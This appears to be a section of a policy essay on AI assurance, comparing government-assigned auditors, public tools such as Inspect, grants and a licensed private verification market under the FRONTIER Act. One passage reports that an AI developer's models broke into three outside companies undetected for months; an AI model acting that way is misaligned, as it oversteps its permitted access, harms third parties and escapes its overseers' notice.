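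A stronger remedy is for a public body to assign the assessor. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. In the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the effect of random assignment alone is unclear. Measuring pollution is also far easier than judging an AI model. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that changing who hires an auditor, along with checking the auditor's work, can make audits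 more honest.

In 2010, Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings but ordered a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the system. Congress also told regulators to remove ratings from their rules, but more than a decade later the same three agencies still issued about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings. If a government makes an assessor compulsory, the resulting monopoly may therefore be hard to undo.

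### Keeping a mandate from favouring one tool

A law can favour one tool, just as it can favour one assessor. If regulators accepted only one test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, the test's owner could charge developers whatever it liked, and developers would concentrate on passing that test. Researchers with a better test would have no customers until the rules changed.

Regulators can reduce this danger by describing what a test must measure and how accurate it must be, then accepting any tool that qualifies. But the table-saw case shows that this isn't enough if one company's patents cover every practical method. Before making a test compulsory, a regulator should get the owner's written promise that anyone may use it on fair terms, and that a neutral steward will take over if the owner withdraws the test. Approval should expire after a year or two, since the test may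 no longer suit newer models.

Standards that companies must follow to comply with the law should be free to read, but the private bodies that write them often sell them. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had to give two campaign groups access to several European toy safety standards because the standards formed part of EU law. The same reasoning could help people read the technical standards being developed for the AI Act, though it would not entitle them to the software or the hidden questions.

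The July version of the FRONTIER Act has one useful safeguard against another closed market. It requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the state of the verification market and on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The SEC's system ran for decades before Congress made a serious effort to reform it. A yearly report at least makes it harder to overlook the problem if two companies end up with all the work.

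### Public tools, public grants or a private market

Governments can build assurance tools themselves (Inspect), pay others to build them (DARPA's contest), or require developers to buy assessments from licensed companies (the FRONTIER Act).

| | Public body builds the tool | Public money, private builders | Regulated private market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Inspect | AI Cyber Challenge | FRONTIER Act |
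| Cost to taxpayers | Staff and computing every year | Prizes or grants, then upkeep | Mainly supervision, since developers retain the verifiers |
| Speed | About a year from setting up the team to releasing Inspect | Two years | Licensing rules due 180 days after the law passes, then time to license and hire |
| Main source of pressure | Ministers and budgets | Officials who choose the projects | Developers who choose the verifier |

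The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. Only part of its work is on Inspect, a publicly available tool that the American institute, private assessors and ordinary researchers all use. Sharing one tool makes more sense than having each of them buy or write their own.

A public body has to follow its government's priorities. The British institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, and the government said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name later that year. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that the institute now calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and doubts that it is independent enough. Inspect kept working through the change in Britain, and its open licence lets others continue it if a future government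 loses interest, but the licence doesn't protect the British institute's own tests or staff.

Hatheway would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with stable funding from governments and charities. The institutes would publish their methods and results, and could study subjects such as privacy that security agencies tend to neglect. This would spread the political risk, because one minister couldn't redirect all of them. But the institutes would still need access to unreleased models, which they can get only if developers grant it or the law requires it.

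Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue for the private market. They expect compulsory verification to attract engineers and auditors to independent work and give insurers evidence for pricing the risks. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act. Their strongest example is from the summer of 2026, when Anthropic searched old records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier without anyone noticing. A verifier with permanent access to the records might have found the break-ins sooner, but a government inspector with the same access could have too.

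Government assessors may have an advantage at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five leading developers, they could be faster and more independent than the private assessment industry that one plan would build from scratch. But a release requirement would be only as strong as the government's capacity to test models. An understaffed office would either delay every model or approve them without adequate testing.

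The approaches also suit different jobs. Test software costs little to copy, so it makes sense to pay for it once with public money and give it away. Assessing a company takes new work every time, and several independent teams are less likely to overlook a problem than a single office is. A public body could therefore own the common software and hidden test questions, and assign licensed assessors to developers.

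The developers could pay for this through a levy. A levy of 0.1 per cent of AI spending, paid into a common fund, would raise at least $10 million every three years from each company in the FRONTIER Act's top group. The fund's budget would need to be protected, because if ministers could cut it whenever an assessment embarrassed them or a favoured company, the assessors would have to please ministers instead of developers.
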